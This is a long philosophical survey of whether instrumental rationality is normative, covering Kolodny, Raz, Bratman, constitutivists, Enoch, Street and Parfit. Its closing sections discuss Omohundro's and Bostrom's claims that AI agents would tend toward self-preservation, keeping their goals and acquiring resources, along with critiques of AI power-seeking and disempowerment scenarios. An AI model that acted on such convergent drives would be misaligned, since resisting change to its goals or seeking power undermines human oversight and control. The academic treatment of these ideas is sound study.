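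This explains the experience of incoherence well for people who hold views about their reasons, but less well for people who act against those views. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and knows she ought to give up the plan, but has done nothing to carry it out. She then decides to poison the office coffee, which she thinks is the only way to kill him. She is going against her own judgement, so on Kolodny's account she has done nothing right. Still, she seems to have met *some* requirement that she was breaking before. The account also places no demand, even an apparent one, on an agent that pursues ends without beliefs about reasons. Such an agent may be unusual among humans, but a claim about every agent has to allow for it.

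Broome came to share some of these doubts. He had treated the wide-scope requirement as one that we ought to satisfy. But in *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he asked whether the fact that rationality requires something of you is a reason to do it, or at least shows that you have one, and found no satisfactory argument that it does. He still accepted the requirement but was no longer confident in the step from the standard claim to the authority claim.

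### Whether instrumental rationality is a myth

Raz goes further than Kolodny and denies that any distinctive kind of rationality concerns ends and means. He accepts that something is wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows she must make an offer, and cheerfully says she never will. As with the collector, he attributes her failure to rational capacities that are working badly, and calls this an executive defect.

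But Raz argues that the same defects occur when no means are involved. One teacher believes that he ought to care about teaching well but can't bring himself to. Another does care, and believes that good teaching requires detailed comments on essays, but is too lazy to write them. Both suffer from weakness of will, but only the second fails to take the means to his end. Chronic dithering can also stop people from adopting ends, not only from pursuing them. Raz concludes that the standards for reasoning about means are the same as those for reasoning about what to do in general. He suspects that philosophers single out means-end reasoning because its norms seem easier than others to fit into a scientific picture of the world.

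Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, accepts much of this but thinks the conclusion is too dramatic. He questions whether Raz's examples involve no means, since someone who dithers over which ends to adopt may also have the end of not wasting time, which her dithering defeats. More importantly, he suggests that if people make the same mistake in choosing means and in adopting ends, we could broaden instrumental rationality to cover every failure to follow one's own advice, instead of abolishing the category. He compares such failures to invalid arguments, and mistakes about what is valuable to arguments with false premises.

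One of his cases shows why the distinction matters. A woman believes that something valuable is in one place and something worthless in another, but she has them reversed. Through inattention to her own beliefs, she goes where she thinks the worthless thing is and gets the valuable one. She has done what she had reason to do, but she has still made a mistake, and we can see this without knowing what is really valuable. Raz could accept the case, since he too separates reasons from good functioning. He replied that Sobel had misread the facilitative principle as a claim that reasons derive from values, when it is only about how some reasons derive from others.

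Sobel seems to have the stronger argument that instrumental rationality exists. An error can be of a distinct kind even if it is related to other errors. But his comparison with validity also shows how little this settles. When an argument has a false premise, making it valid may only lead someone more efficiently to a false conclusion. Similarly, the thief could plan faultlessly in this sense without having any reason to plan well.

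Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees that taking the means is part of functioning well as an agent, but denies that this explains all of the principle's normative significance. We can judge that someone's eyesight is poor without telling him to see better, whereas calling someone incoherent seems to imply that he should change. Raz can reply that incoherence doesn't always require a change. *A Reprise* describes a smoker who wants to give up and believes that the only plan that will work is to stop at once, but who is still working up the nerve to form the intention. Raz thinks he isn't irrational, or not yet. That seems right, but the smoker, unlike the collector, doesn't believe that he must form the intention *now*.

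Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees with Raz that we can do without instrumental rationality, but for a different reason. He thinks that agents' attitudes do have a structure of their own, and that philosophers have described it wrongly. Suppose you intend to respect a friend's privacy and therefore intend to knock before entering her room. Knocking is what respecting her privacy consists in on this occasion, rather than a tool for producing a state of respect. Similarly, someone who wants a light vegetarian meal may see a salad on the menu and want it for its own sake. In both cases, the agent reasons from a general intention to a more specific one without choosing a means to an end.

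Sylvan holds that agents act for the sake of things they value, and that this relation, not that of means to ends, gives rational action its order. His examples show that philosophers apply the word "means" too freely, but they help less with the collector. The letter isn't part of having a complete set, and the collector doesn't value letter-writing. Sylvan's own paradigm of instrumental reasoning, if there is any such reasoning, is someone who intends to bring about peace, believes disarmament would help, and so intends disarmament. Writing the letter is a means in the same way, so a reader who accepts everything Sylvan says about knocking and salads can still ask whether the collector ought to write it.

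### Resting the norm on consistent belief

One way to answer Kolodny is to show that the collector breaks a rule we already accept. Broome had tried to extend logic from beliefs to intentions. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true, and to intend something is to be set to *make* a proposition true. If the collector is set to make it true that it completes its set, and this can be true only if it writes, then it must be set to make it true that it writes. Wallace objects that this reasoning also applies to consequences an agent needn't intend. To get to his class he must drive over a street covered in acorns, so by the same reasoning he must be set to make it true that he crushes acorns, yet he doesn't have to intend to crush them. Broome can distinguish means from mere consequences, but he then has to say what intending involves beyond being set to make something true.

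Wallace looks for the inconsistency in the agent's beliefs instead. He claims that nobody can intend to do something without believing it possible. So the collector believes three things:

- It is possible for it to complete its collection.
- This is possible only if it intends to write.
- It does not intend to write.

These can't all be true. The collector can restore consistency by forming the intention, or by giving up the collection and with it the belief that completing it is possible. If this argument works, the means-end principle is an application of the rule against inconsistent beliefs. Setiya defends a version with a stronger premise, that intending to do something involves believing one *will* do it.

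But the collector might make its beliefs consistent without forming the intention to write, by wishfully believing that it already has that intention. Wallace and Setiya both answer that a false belief about one's own intentions is itself irrational. Wallace argues that a minimally self-aware agent can easily find out what it intends, and that if it can't discover an intention this way, it isn't required to take the means to carry it out. That may be true of people, but it is a substantial assumption about agents in general, some of which may be bad at reporting on themselves.

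The claims about intention have exceptions too. Bratman describes a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that he tends to go on autopilot once he is on his bicycle. He intends to stop without believing that he will, so Setiya's premise fails for him. Wallace's weaker premise allows for the cyclist, but it explains less. If someone intends both to go to a game and not to go, he believes that each is possible, and those beliefs are consistent. Something else must explain why his intentions are inconsistent, and it might explain means-end coherence as well.

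Raz doubts that inconsistent belief is the source of the trouble. People who wrongly think they can do something may waste much effort on it, but the collector makes no effort, so its false belief is harmless. He also denies that we have any reason to avoid contradictions as such. Learning that our beliefs conflict tells us that at least one is false, but most of us already know that. In the ancient paradox of the heap, it seems that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains plainly does. People rightly keep accepting most of the claims that generate the paradox while they look for a solution. If Raz is right, basing the means-end principle on consistent belief does not answer Kolodny's question, because we would still have to ask why an agent ought to have consistent beliefs.

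### Self-governance and the reasons an agent already has

In 2009, Bratman answered Kolodny by arguing that we have a reason to govern ourselves, in the same basic way that we have a reason to care for our children. He held that coherence is part of self-governance, not merely a way of promoting it. An agent that keeps an end while refusing the means isn't directing its own conduct, at least on that matter. The reason therefore applies on each occasion, not just to the general habit of being coherent.

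This also gives Bratman a reply to the case of the thief who can't abandon his burglary. Someone who can't revise an end isn't governing himself in that part of his life, whatever he does about the means. The thief therefore has no reason to be coherent there, and so coherence gives him no reason to cut the alarm. But he would still be irrational if he did nothing, so Bratman has to allow that rationality sometimes requires what we have no reason to do. John Brunero adds a harder case, in which the thief doesn't know that he is stuck, reflects carefully, and decides to go ahead and cut the alarm. This thief seems to be governing himself, so he would again have the unwelcome reason to cut it.

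Even if Bratman can handle this case, his reason to be coherent comes from the value of self-governance. He may be right that self-governance is valuable for people. But then an agent ought to be coherent because self-governance is good, much as it ought not to torture because torture is bad. This supports the authority claim only for agents whose self-governance is worth having, a narrower result than a derivation from practical reasoning alone would give.

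Others try to do without a special reason for coherence. In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), Kiesewetter argues that an incoherent agent always goes against reasons it has anyway. Kolodny and Errol Lord have defended similar views. In the simplest version, the collector either ought not to hold its belief about the dealer, ought not to intend to complete its collection, or ought to intend to write. In each case, one of its attitudes is wrong by itself, and the incoherence is a sign of that.

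The difficulty is that reasons often permit more than one option. Suppose a shopper needs a can of beans, and the can on the left is exactly as good as the one on the right. It isn't true that she ought to intend to take the left one, or that she ought not to. If she intends to take it but refuses to reach for it, she is incoherent, but not because any of her intentions was wrong on its own. Schroeder suggests that her choice of the left can tips the balance in its favour. But then intentions do create reasons, at least in ties, and the bootstrapping problem returns on a small scale.

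A subtler version considers intentions in combination. Suppose the collector isn't going to form the intention to write and is in a position to know this. It ought then to conclude that it won't complete the collection. Intending to complete it is therefore pointless, and takes at least a little effort, since an agent has to keep track of its intentions. So dropping the intention would be better than keeping it without writing the letter. Keeping it and writing the letter might be better still. Either way, the collector's actual combination of intentions isn't the best one available. Jonathan Way similarly argues that there is a reason for coherence itself, because such an intention wastes psychological resources.

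This is perhaps the most persuasive case that the collector ought to change *something*, because it appeals only to ordinary considerations about pointless effort. But it assumes that agents ought to know what they don't intend, and it doesn't explain why any escape from incoherence seems to be an improvement. For example, a doctor might intend to cure a patient but not intend to order the drug that will do it, when she ought to do both. If she becomes coherent by dropping her intention to cure the patient, she meets a requirement she was violating but has fewer of the intentions she ought to have.

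One could say that by giving up, the doctor does something necessary for ordering the drug, namely "order it or give up". By the same reasoning, someone who ought to post a letter does part of what she ought to do by burning it. The reasoning would also let the doctor satisfy a requirement by staying incoherent, since "order the drug or stay incoherent" is just as necessary for ordering it.

### Coherence as a demand of its own kind

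Cases like the doctor's suggest that the demand for coherence doesn't just derive from other reasons. Brunero's *Instrumental Rationality* (2020) explains what is wrong with means-end incoherence in terms of what it takes for beliefs and intentions to succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the agent carries it out. If the collector is right that it will complete its set only if it intends to write, then without that intention it won't complete the set, and its intention to do so will fail. If it completes the set anyway, its belief was false. The collector can therefore know in advance, without knowing anything about stamps, that its belief and its intention to complete the set can't both succeed.

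This gives a clear sense in which the collector makes a mistake as an agent. It applies to the belief and the intention at once, which Kolodny thought a single reason couldn't do. It is less clear whether it provides a reason. It is better for an intention to burgle a house to fail, and a thief who has made sure of failing hasn't thereby done anything he ought not to do.

Alex Worsnip, in *Fitting Things Together* (2021), proposes that coherence gives agents reasons to treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits when they deliberate. These are not reasons to write letters or cut alarms, or even to have particular attitudes. When the collector considers what to do, it may weigh writing against giving up its collection, but it shouldn't count "keep the end, keep the belief and don't write" among its options. The thief has the same reason, which doesn't favour cutting the alarm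 over going home.

If Worsnip is right, every agent that deliberates has a genuine reason connected with coherence, whatever its ends. That would be closer to the authority claim than anything Broome's formula establishes by itself, but it would still be a reason about which options to consider. Worsnip explains why the incoherent option should be excluded by saying that it is simply fitting to deliberate in that way. He may be entitled to stop there, since explanations of reasons have to stop somewhere. But if a collector saw nothing fitting about it, Worsnip would have given it no further consideration in favour of ruling the option out.

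## Whether norms follow from being an agent at all (from 2006)

Worsnip stops at the claim that ruling out incoherent options is a fitting way to deliberate. Constitutivists try to go further and derive such norms from what it is to be an agent. If they are right, a stamp collector that saw nothing wrong with ignoring the means to its ends would be like a chess player who saw no point in checkmate.

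### Checkmate and toasters

Suppose a chess player asks mid-game why she should try to checkmate her opponent. The obvious answer is that she is playing chess. She can put off an easy checkmate to try out an idea, or let a child win, but if nothing she did had any connection with checkmate, she would only be pushing pieces around a board. She can still ask why she should play chess at all, but while she is playing, she can't treat caring about checkmate as optional, because trying for it is part of the game.

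Michael Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing set a standard of success for their members. Anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what a good one does, and the same goes for burglars and tennis players. Pebbles and smudges have no such standard, since no smudge is better at being a smudge than another. Smith thinks agents do have one, as toasters do. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025) argues that constitutivism is Aristotelianism in new terminology.

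A standard of this sort doesn't yet give anyone a reason to meet it. The rules of chess, for example, bind only people with good enough reason to play. Luca Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) says that constitutivists therefore have to show both that the nature of agency yields norms of rationality or morality and that agency isn't optional the way chess is.

Accounts that derive norms from agency also have to avoid a problem that threatened Kant's argument about willing the means. If following a norm is what makes something an agent, then anything that breaks the norm isn't an agent, and the norm never applied to it. The usual reply is that agents can meet the standard to different degrees. A player who blunders into a draw was still trying to win, and a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one. The standard therefore has to be one that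 an action can fail to meet and still count as an action.

### Self-constitution and self-understanding

Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) develops her earlier idea that willing an end means giving a law to oneself. She thinks that in acting, agents aim to constitute themselves, which means becoming unified authors of what they do. Suppose the collector wants both to write its letter and to sort its duplicates. If the stronger desire simply moved its hands, the collector itself would have done nothing. To act, it must choose on a principle it can stand by on other occasions. Korsgaard concludes that agents have to follow the hypothetical imperative, which makes them effective, and the categorical imperative, which makes their actions their own. She calls acting our "plight", since even deciding to do nothing is a choice.

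But a principle can unify an agent without being moral. "Always do what brings in the rarest stamps" applies to every choice and could unify a stamp collector. To get to morality, Korsgaard argues that reasons are public, so that one agent's reasons also have force for others. That is close to the step where Gewirth's argument failed, from "my needs are a reason for me" to "my needs are a reason for you".

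David Velleman proposes that agents aim at understanding themselves. He asks us to imagine walking up Fifth Avenue and suddenly forgetting why we are there. We would stop until we remembered. Velleman thinks this shows that we hold back from doing what we can't make sense of, and that a reason for an action is something that would make it intelligible to the person doing it. The collector knows that it wants the last stamp and that only a letter will get it, so it would find its own failure to write puzzling. This gives the means-end principle some support, but a collector that knew it was hopeless at writing letters could understand its failure perfectly well. Velleman claims only that the aim tends to push creatures who have to make sense of one another toward morality, not that it requires morality.

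Nobody disputes what chess players are trying to do, but two careful philosophers credit agents with very different aims, and most agents have noticed neither aim in themselves. This is some reason to doubt both accounts.

### Smith's ideal agent

Smith starts from less. He takes from Hume the view that an agent acts when a desire for some end and a belief about how to achieve it together cause its body to move. So an agent needs a capacity to know the world and a capacity to realise its desires in it. An ideal agent has both to the full, and would exercise them in a wide range of possible circumstances. Hume could accept all this, and would add that an ideal agent might desire anything. Smith argues that this addition leads to a contradiction, and that removing the contradiction leads to morality:

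1. Suppose an agent wants, for its own sake, to believe that its stamps are genuine.
2. If it is ideal at realising its desires, it will believe this whether or not it is true.
3. If it is ideal at knowing the world, its belief will depend on whether it is true.
4. It can't do both, so an ideal agent must have something that prevents this conflict.
5. A desire not to interfere with its own present capacity for knowledge would prevent it, if that desire overrode wishes like the one about the stamps. Smith can think of nothing else that would work as well, so he concludes that every ideal agent has this desire.
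6. An agent that arranges to deceive itself tomorrow is no closer to ideal than one that deceives itself today. So an ideal agent also wants to preserve its capacities for later and leave them free to work. For example, it won't lay traps for its future self in case its tastes change.
7. An agent directly controls only its present beliefs and desires. Its later ones are beyond its direct control, just as other people's are. So an ideal agent wants to protect the capacities of everyone whom its actions affect.

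Every ideal agent therefore has two overriding desires, to help and not to interfere. On Smith's theory of value, something is good relative to an agent if an ideal version of that agent would want it for its own sake, and whatever shows that it is good in this sense is a reason to want it. So every agent has reason to help and not to interfere.

Smith derives familiar duties from this result. Suppose a young man promises to meet a friend at the movies and then doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it. He has interfered with her knowledge by giving her a false belief about where he would be. He has also interfered with her desires, because she gave up an evening for a desire that had no chance of being satisfied. By the same reasoning, the stamp collector ought not to trick its rival out of a stamp.

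A follower of Hume could resist the argument at step 4 by judging separately how much agents know and how well they get what they want. An ideal agent's mind would then have some tension in it. Smith considers this the Humean's best reply, but thinks we should prefer an account of ideal agency with less tension if we can find one. That seems reasonable for the conflict he describes, but it would take much more argument to show that an ideal agent would help strangers.

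Michael Bukoski's *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016) objects to the later steps. Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* answers his objections on Smith's behalf, without being convinced that Smith's project succeeds. One objection is that "ideal agent" changes meaning. In the derivation it means an excellent specimen of an agent, but in the theory of value it means a fully rational version of oneself, well placed to judge what is desirable. An excellent agent could lack that judgment, just as an excellent burglar may be a poor judge of whether to burgle. Lindeman replies that a good judge must not be right by luck. A judge without the protective desires might sabotage its own ability to form true beliefs, so a fully rational agent needs them too. This is a good answer for the desire to protect one's own thinking, but it extends to the desire to protect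 other people's only if a threat to their thinking also threatens one's own.

Another objection concerns step 6. A good missile blows itself up on reaching its target, so it isn't obvious why a good agent should preserve its capacities. Lindeman points out that even a missile has to hold together until it has done its job, and argues that an agent's job is never done. People who care for their families or look after their health don't finish doing so, as they might finish telling a joke. But the stamp collector wants only to complete its collection. Once it has done so, it seems to have no further use for its capacities, like the missile. Lindeman could say that the function of agency is to realise whatever desires an agent has, and that this function has no end point even if a particular desire does. That would make the collector a defective agent for not caring what happens to it after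 it has everything it wants, which is hard to believe unless one already thinks that agents ought to be prudent.

Bukoski also questions the comparison between other people and one's future self. I will become my future self but never my neighbour, and unless Smith can explain why this doesn't matter, he seems to be assuming the impartiality he wants to derive. Lindeman thinks Smith has a better argument, which relies on agents' dependence on each other. The collector might one day need help from anyone, so to be certain of not damaging its own future capacities, it must protect everyone's. She admits that this is demanding, since it covers people the collector will almost certainly never need.

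However, if mere possibilities count as reasons to help others, they also count as reasons not to. The person the collector helps today might later save its life or burn its album. In the mountain hut with food for only one, the collector can be sure of keeping its own capacities only by letting its rival lose his. An agent that tried to protect itself in every possible situation would therefore have no general policy of helping, so the last step of the derivation fails.

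In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects the answer he gave in his best-known book to whether what people want for its own sake is open to rational criticism. He again looks to the metaphysics of agency for a better answer.

### The shmagent

David Enoch's objection would apply even if all these derivations worked. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), he imagines someone who accepts everything Korsgaard says about the nature of action, including that acting requires aiming at self-constitution, but still asks why they should act. This person is happy to be a shmagent, which is very like an agent but lacks the aim that makes something an agent. A shmagent could ask the same question if that aim were self-understanding or anything else. Enoch's *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails* (2020) argues that Smith's version is vulnerable too.

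Enoch argues that someone who has no reason to play chess has no reason to try for checkmate, and that the rules of chess can't supply a reason to play. If agency is similar, its norms matter only to those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason has to come from somewhere else. Constitutivism would then leave at least one reason unexplained, and all the others would depend on it.

Ferrero denies that agency is like chess. A chess player can leave the board and consider whether to go on playing, but considering whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency. So is every other activity someone might take up instead. The shmagent therefore cannot question agency from outside it. If he asks for reasons and weighs the answers, he is already an agent, and if he only makes the sounds, he poses no challenge.

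Agents can stop being agents, as they do when they fall asleep or kill themselves. But someone considering suicide is still weighing reasons, and if she decided on it, she would still have to take the means to it.

Enoch had suggested that a shmagent who couldn't leave the game of agency might play it half-heartedly and under protest, without accepting its aim as his own. Ferrero replies that this makes sense only for ordinary games. Someone forced to play chess at gunpoint may just pretend to play, making all the right moves while caring only about staying alive. But only agents can pretend, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

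Ferrero has the stronger argument about whether a shmagent could exist as a critic, but it is less clear that Enoch needs such a critic. Enoch argues in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010) that the norms built into agency may be just as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have. Being unable to leave a practice doesn't give anyone a reason to take part in it, just as being unable to shake off a craving doesn't show that it is worth satisfying. Enoch compares the sceptic to a philosopher who thinks that writing papers corrupts the mind and says so in a paper. Her position may be embarrassing, but if her argument is good, it is still a problem for other people who write papers.

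Ferrero could accept much of this. He says his reply disarms the shmagent without refuting him. He also leaves room for sceptics who argue from inside agency, though he thinks it is up to them to find an inconsistency there. He discusses a limit that Barry Stroud found in similar arguments against scepticism about the external world. Such arguments may show that we can't consistently reject a belief, but not that the belief is true. Ferrero suspects that reasoning about what to do may differ from reasoning about the world in this respect, but he doesn't show that it does.

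Other constitutivists reject Enoch's demand for a reason to be an agent. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. This seems right, since we can say that a passer-by has a reason to pull a child out of a pond without first showing that she has a reason to be a creature that has reasons. Silverstein similarly holds that agency's norms have authority because normative questions don't arise from any standpoint outside agency, not because we are unable to escape agency. These replies answer one objection, but constitutivists still have to explain why the nature of agency gives agents reasons and not just a standard for evaluating agents.

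In *What it Takes to Successfully Ground Rationality Norms in a Constitutive Account*, Swanepoel (2019) accepts the demand and tries to meet it. She argues that we choose to be agents and keep choosing it, moved by a drive to establish the worth of being agents. But she also treats this drive as part of agency, so a shmagent could ask why it should want to have the drive.

### Exceptions on Tuesdays

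Olof Leffler's *Rationality, Shmationality* (2024) argues that the shmagency objection undermines the view that agency leads to coherence, as well as the view that it leads to morality. Many people who doubt that agency leads to morality still expect it to lead to coherence. One of the paper's main examples is the means-end principle.

Leffler concedes that agents can't argue their way out of agency, but asks about creatures that were never agents by the constitutivist's definition. Suppose being an agent requires commitment to the means-end principle. Leffler's Mercurians, whose desires and values change with fashion, have no such commitment. They take the means to their ends often enough to survive, but only because wanting something tends to draw their attention to ways of getting it. They are also intelligent, knowledgeable and reflective, so a Mercurian can ask whether to adopt the means-end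 principle without already being committed to it. Constitutivists wanted to explain why the principle binds everyone sophisticated enough to give and ask for reasons, but their explanation doesn't cover the Mercurians, who are sophisticated enough to do so.

A constitutivist might say that being an agent is valuable, so the Mercurians ought to become agents. Leffler replies that this value isn't a reason to prefer agency to close alternatives. He imagines creatures that follow a principle just like the means-end principle, except that it doesn't apply at 2:00 am on Tuesdays. They would do about as well as we do, and in some situations irrational people do better, for instance if a burglar will kill your family unless you become irrational. Leffler allows that being an agent may have some value, but he argues that the constitutivist needed to show that we should be agents rather than shmagents.

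This second argument sets a high standard, since something can be worth having without being better than every alternative. The Mercurians are more troubling. The natural response, counting them as agents because they usually take the means to their ends, would also count the creatures with the Tuesday exception and a stamp collector that takes the means to all its ends except this one. If usually taking the means is enough to be an agent, nothing in the nature of agency condemns the collector's failure to write.

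The constitutivist can find fault with the collector only by saying that agents accept a principle that has no exceptions and sometimes fail to follow it, like chess players who blunder. That could be true of human beings, but an agent's behaviour will often fit a principle with exceptions just as well. We know what chess players accept only because chess has written rules.

### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

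Sharon Street defends a position between Korsgaard's and Enoch's. She agrees with constitutivists that anyone who values something is subject to standards of coherence, but she denies that valuing commits them to any particular values. On her view, part of valuing an end is seeing some reason to take what one recognises as the necessary means. Suppose the collector, with its full attention on the matter, said that it had every reason to complete its set, that it could do so only by writing a letter, and that it had no reason at all to write one. Street would say that it didn't really value the set. But people who are distracted or haven't thought things through often miss such connections, and they are then making a mistake by their own standards.

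An agent's values come from evolution, upbringing and chance. Its reasons are whatever follows from those values by the standards of coherence, so agents that start with different values can have very different reasons. Street calls this view Humean constructivism, to distinguish it from Korsgaard's Kantian constructivism.

Street accepts the most uncomfortable consequence of her view, which is that an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. Allan Gibbard imagined this Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. His beliefs are true, his plans are consistent, and nothing else he cares about gives him a reason not to torture. Street concludes that he makes no mistake. The rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him, but they come from our values, not his.

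Derek Parfit thought that some patterns of concern are irrational even if they are coherent. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one suffering, and when Tuesday comes he will hate the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

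Street answered in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that we find this obvious because we don't imagine the case in enough detail. We picture someone much like ourselves with one strange habit, and that person probably would be making a mistake by his own standards. To make him ideally coherent, we would have to describe a whole life in which his plans and emotions fitted his indifference. He would then be so unlike any human that we should be less confident in our reaction to him.

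This reply is only partly convincing. However strange we make the man, he will be in agony on Tuesday and will want it to stop. His Monday preferences may be consistent with each other, but they conflict with the ones he knows he will have the next day. That conflict is incoherent only if some requirement connects an agent's present concerns with its later ones. Smith's derivation would provide one, since a man who books the worse operation interferes with his later self. But Street can reject that requirement, as Bukoski's missile example suggests. Parfit doesn't rely on it either. He thinks the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it, and that reason doesn't come from the nature of agency. So even if Parfit is right about this case, that doesn't support constitutivism.

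Street's account of coherence also has a drawback. If an attentive collector that sees no reason to write doesn't really value its set, then it hasn't made a mistake. Street can fault only a collector that hasn't considered its attitudes together, or one that sees a reason to write and still doesn't. And if some agents pursue ends without any views about reasons, her account doesn't explain what they do wrong when they ignore the means to those ends.

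### Whether an inescapable norm has authority

The means-end principle is the most likely candidate for a norm that comes with agency. But even if it does come with agency, it might be only a formal norm, like the rules of chess. Ferrero's *Constitutivism, Moral* gives the example of a knife. We can tell whether a knife is good without having a reason to do anything about it, and if someone is using a perfect knife as a weapon, we may have conclusive reason to destroy it. Likewise, a coherent Caligula is a better specimen of an agent than a muddled one, but that doesn't show that anything counts in favour of his being coherent.

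Constitutivists can point out that a knife doesn't have aims, and that someone who breaks Jacob's rhyming rule needn't be failing at anything she was trying to do. But if aiming at coherence is part of being an agent, a collector that ignores the means fails by a standard it has already adopted. This makes the means-end principle less alien than the rhyming rule, and it is a good case for the standard claim. It doesn't establish the authority claim because, as Enoch argues, the fact that an aim is mine and I can never get rid of it explains why I keep pursuing it but not why I should.

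Inescapability also differs from the collective importance that Woods finds in etiquette and law. Someone alone on an island can ignore table manners, but the means-end principle could still apply to her even though nobody would enforce it. The fact that it applies would not by itself give her a reason to follow it.

McPherson's account resembles constitutivism and comes closer to what constitutivists want. When the woman torn between morality and prudence asks what she ought to do, he explains her "ought" by the norms of a particular activity, choosing between options non-arbitrarily. But he is explaining a concept and doesn't try to show that everyone must engage in the activity. If she would rather toss a coin, she has stopped asking what she ought to do, but that doesn't refute her. A shmagent can therefore ask why anyone should choose non-arbitrarily without threatening the analysis.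 Error theorists can accept it too, since it leaves open whether any option is the one she ought to choose.

If authority works this way, a norm has it because the norm helps settle what to do, not because agents can't avoid it. The means-end principle may well help in this way. It would be odd for the woman to conclude that she ought to stay and help, and then treat it as an open question whether to do what helping required. But this supports the principle only for ends that her deliberation has endorsed. The thief can't avoid the principle either, but that doesn't give him a reason to cut the alarm.

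## Whether universally useful means become universal values (from 2008)

Constitutivists look for common norms in what agents are, but agents might also come to share values because of what they need. The stamp collector, the madman with his button and Parfit's man who ignores Tuesdays want very different things, but all of them would find money useful, and each has to survive long enough to act. If nearly every end calls for the same few means, perhaps every agent ought to value those means.

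### The means that most goals share

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain tendencies, even if their goals look harmless. He called these tendencies drives and held that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". On his account, a goal-seeking system will be driven to model and improve its own workings. As it improves, it will clarify its goals and come to represent them with a utility function, like the agents in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. His earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), lists four drives of such systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

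In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, across a wide range of goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. For example, most people file their tax returns without having a drive to do so, because filing helps them avoid trouble whatever else they want.

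If the last stamp will take a month to arrive, the collector has an instrumental reason to survive the month, even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to go on wanting the stamp, because it may not collect the parcel if its goal changes before then. Bostrom thinks that keeping one's final goals is in a sense more basic than survival. A software agent that can copy itself may not care whether a particular copy survives, as long as some copy still has the goal.

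Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep its promises, or because others have preferences about what it wants. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part would take more resources than it is likely to be worth. Besides survival and stable goals, his list includes greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

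### Useful, pursued and worth pursuing

Three claims about money are distinct: that it is useful for most goals, that most agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would be right to pursue it. Bostrom claims that the means on his list are useful and infers that agents will probably pursue them, but he doesn't claim that agents ought to. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he sets aside whether an intelligent agent's behaviour would be prudent or morally justified.

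It is doubtful even that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take time he would rather spend on other things and would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would just keep you waiting if it stopped to acquire resources or improve its mind. A superintelligent agent might get these things with little sacrifice, but Gallow argues that we can't know this without knowing something about its desires, because they determine what counts as a sacrifice.

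David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would serve many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want to be paid each month, but very few want to rule the world. He argues that people who expect artificial agents to disempower humanity need a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that many agents are likely to seek power to a degree that would be catastrophic if they succeeded.

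One argument for the stronger claim is that developers will build agents whose goals differ from the ones people want them to have. Thorstad replies that a small difference wouldn't lead an agent to disempower humanity. An agent that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it would hardly overthrow humanity to promote them. To do that, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care enough about something else to outweigh the harm. As evidence that language models understand such limits, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a bad plan when someone described it, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do while pursuing a goal of its own. Still, Thorstad is right that the usefulness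 of power isn't enough to show that an agent would seize it, because that also depends on what else the agent cares about.

### Mijic's universal values

In 2008 Roko Mijic, who blogged about transhumanism, suggested that we should adopt as final values whatever nearly all agents would value as means. He called these "universal instrumental values" and thought they would make a more objective morality than a list of things that humans happen to like, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship.

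An early objection was that agents don't share these values. Suppose one agent wants as much pleasure in the world as possible and another wants as much suffering. Both want resources, but each wants them for itself and its allies and would rather the other had none. Mijic answered that he was considering each agent in isolation. But then his proposal has the same gap as Gewirth's argument. Every agent can truly say "Resources are useful to me," but that gives none of them a reason to want anyone else to have resources.

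Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, replied in his essay "Invisible Frameworks" (2008). He denied that any means are strictly universal, because for any action there could be a mind whose only goal was to avoid it. If we decide how much weight to give to different possible minds, we may find things that a large majority would do, such as accept free energy. But he argued that valuing such things for their own sake means losing sight of what they were for. Driving is useful for buying chocolate, getting to dinner parties and much else, so on Mijic's proposal we should apparently drive around with no destination. Similarly, if the stamp collector valued money for its own sake, it might refuse to spend any on the last stamp.

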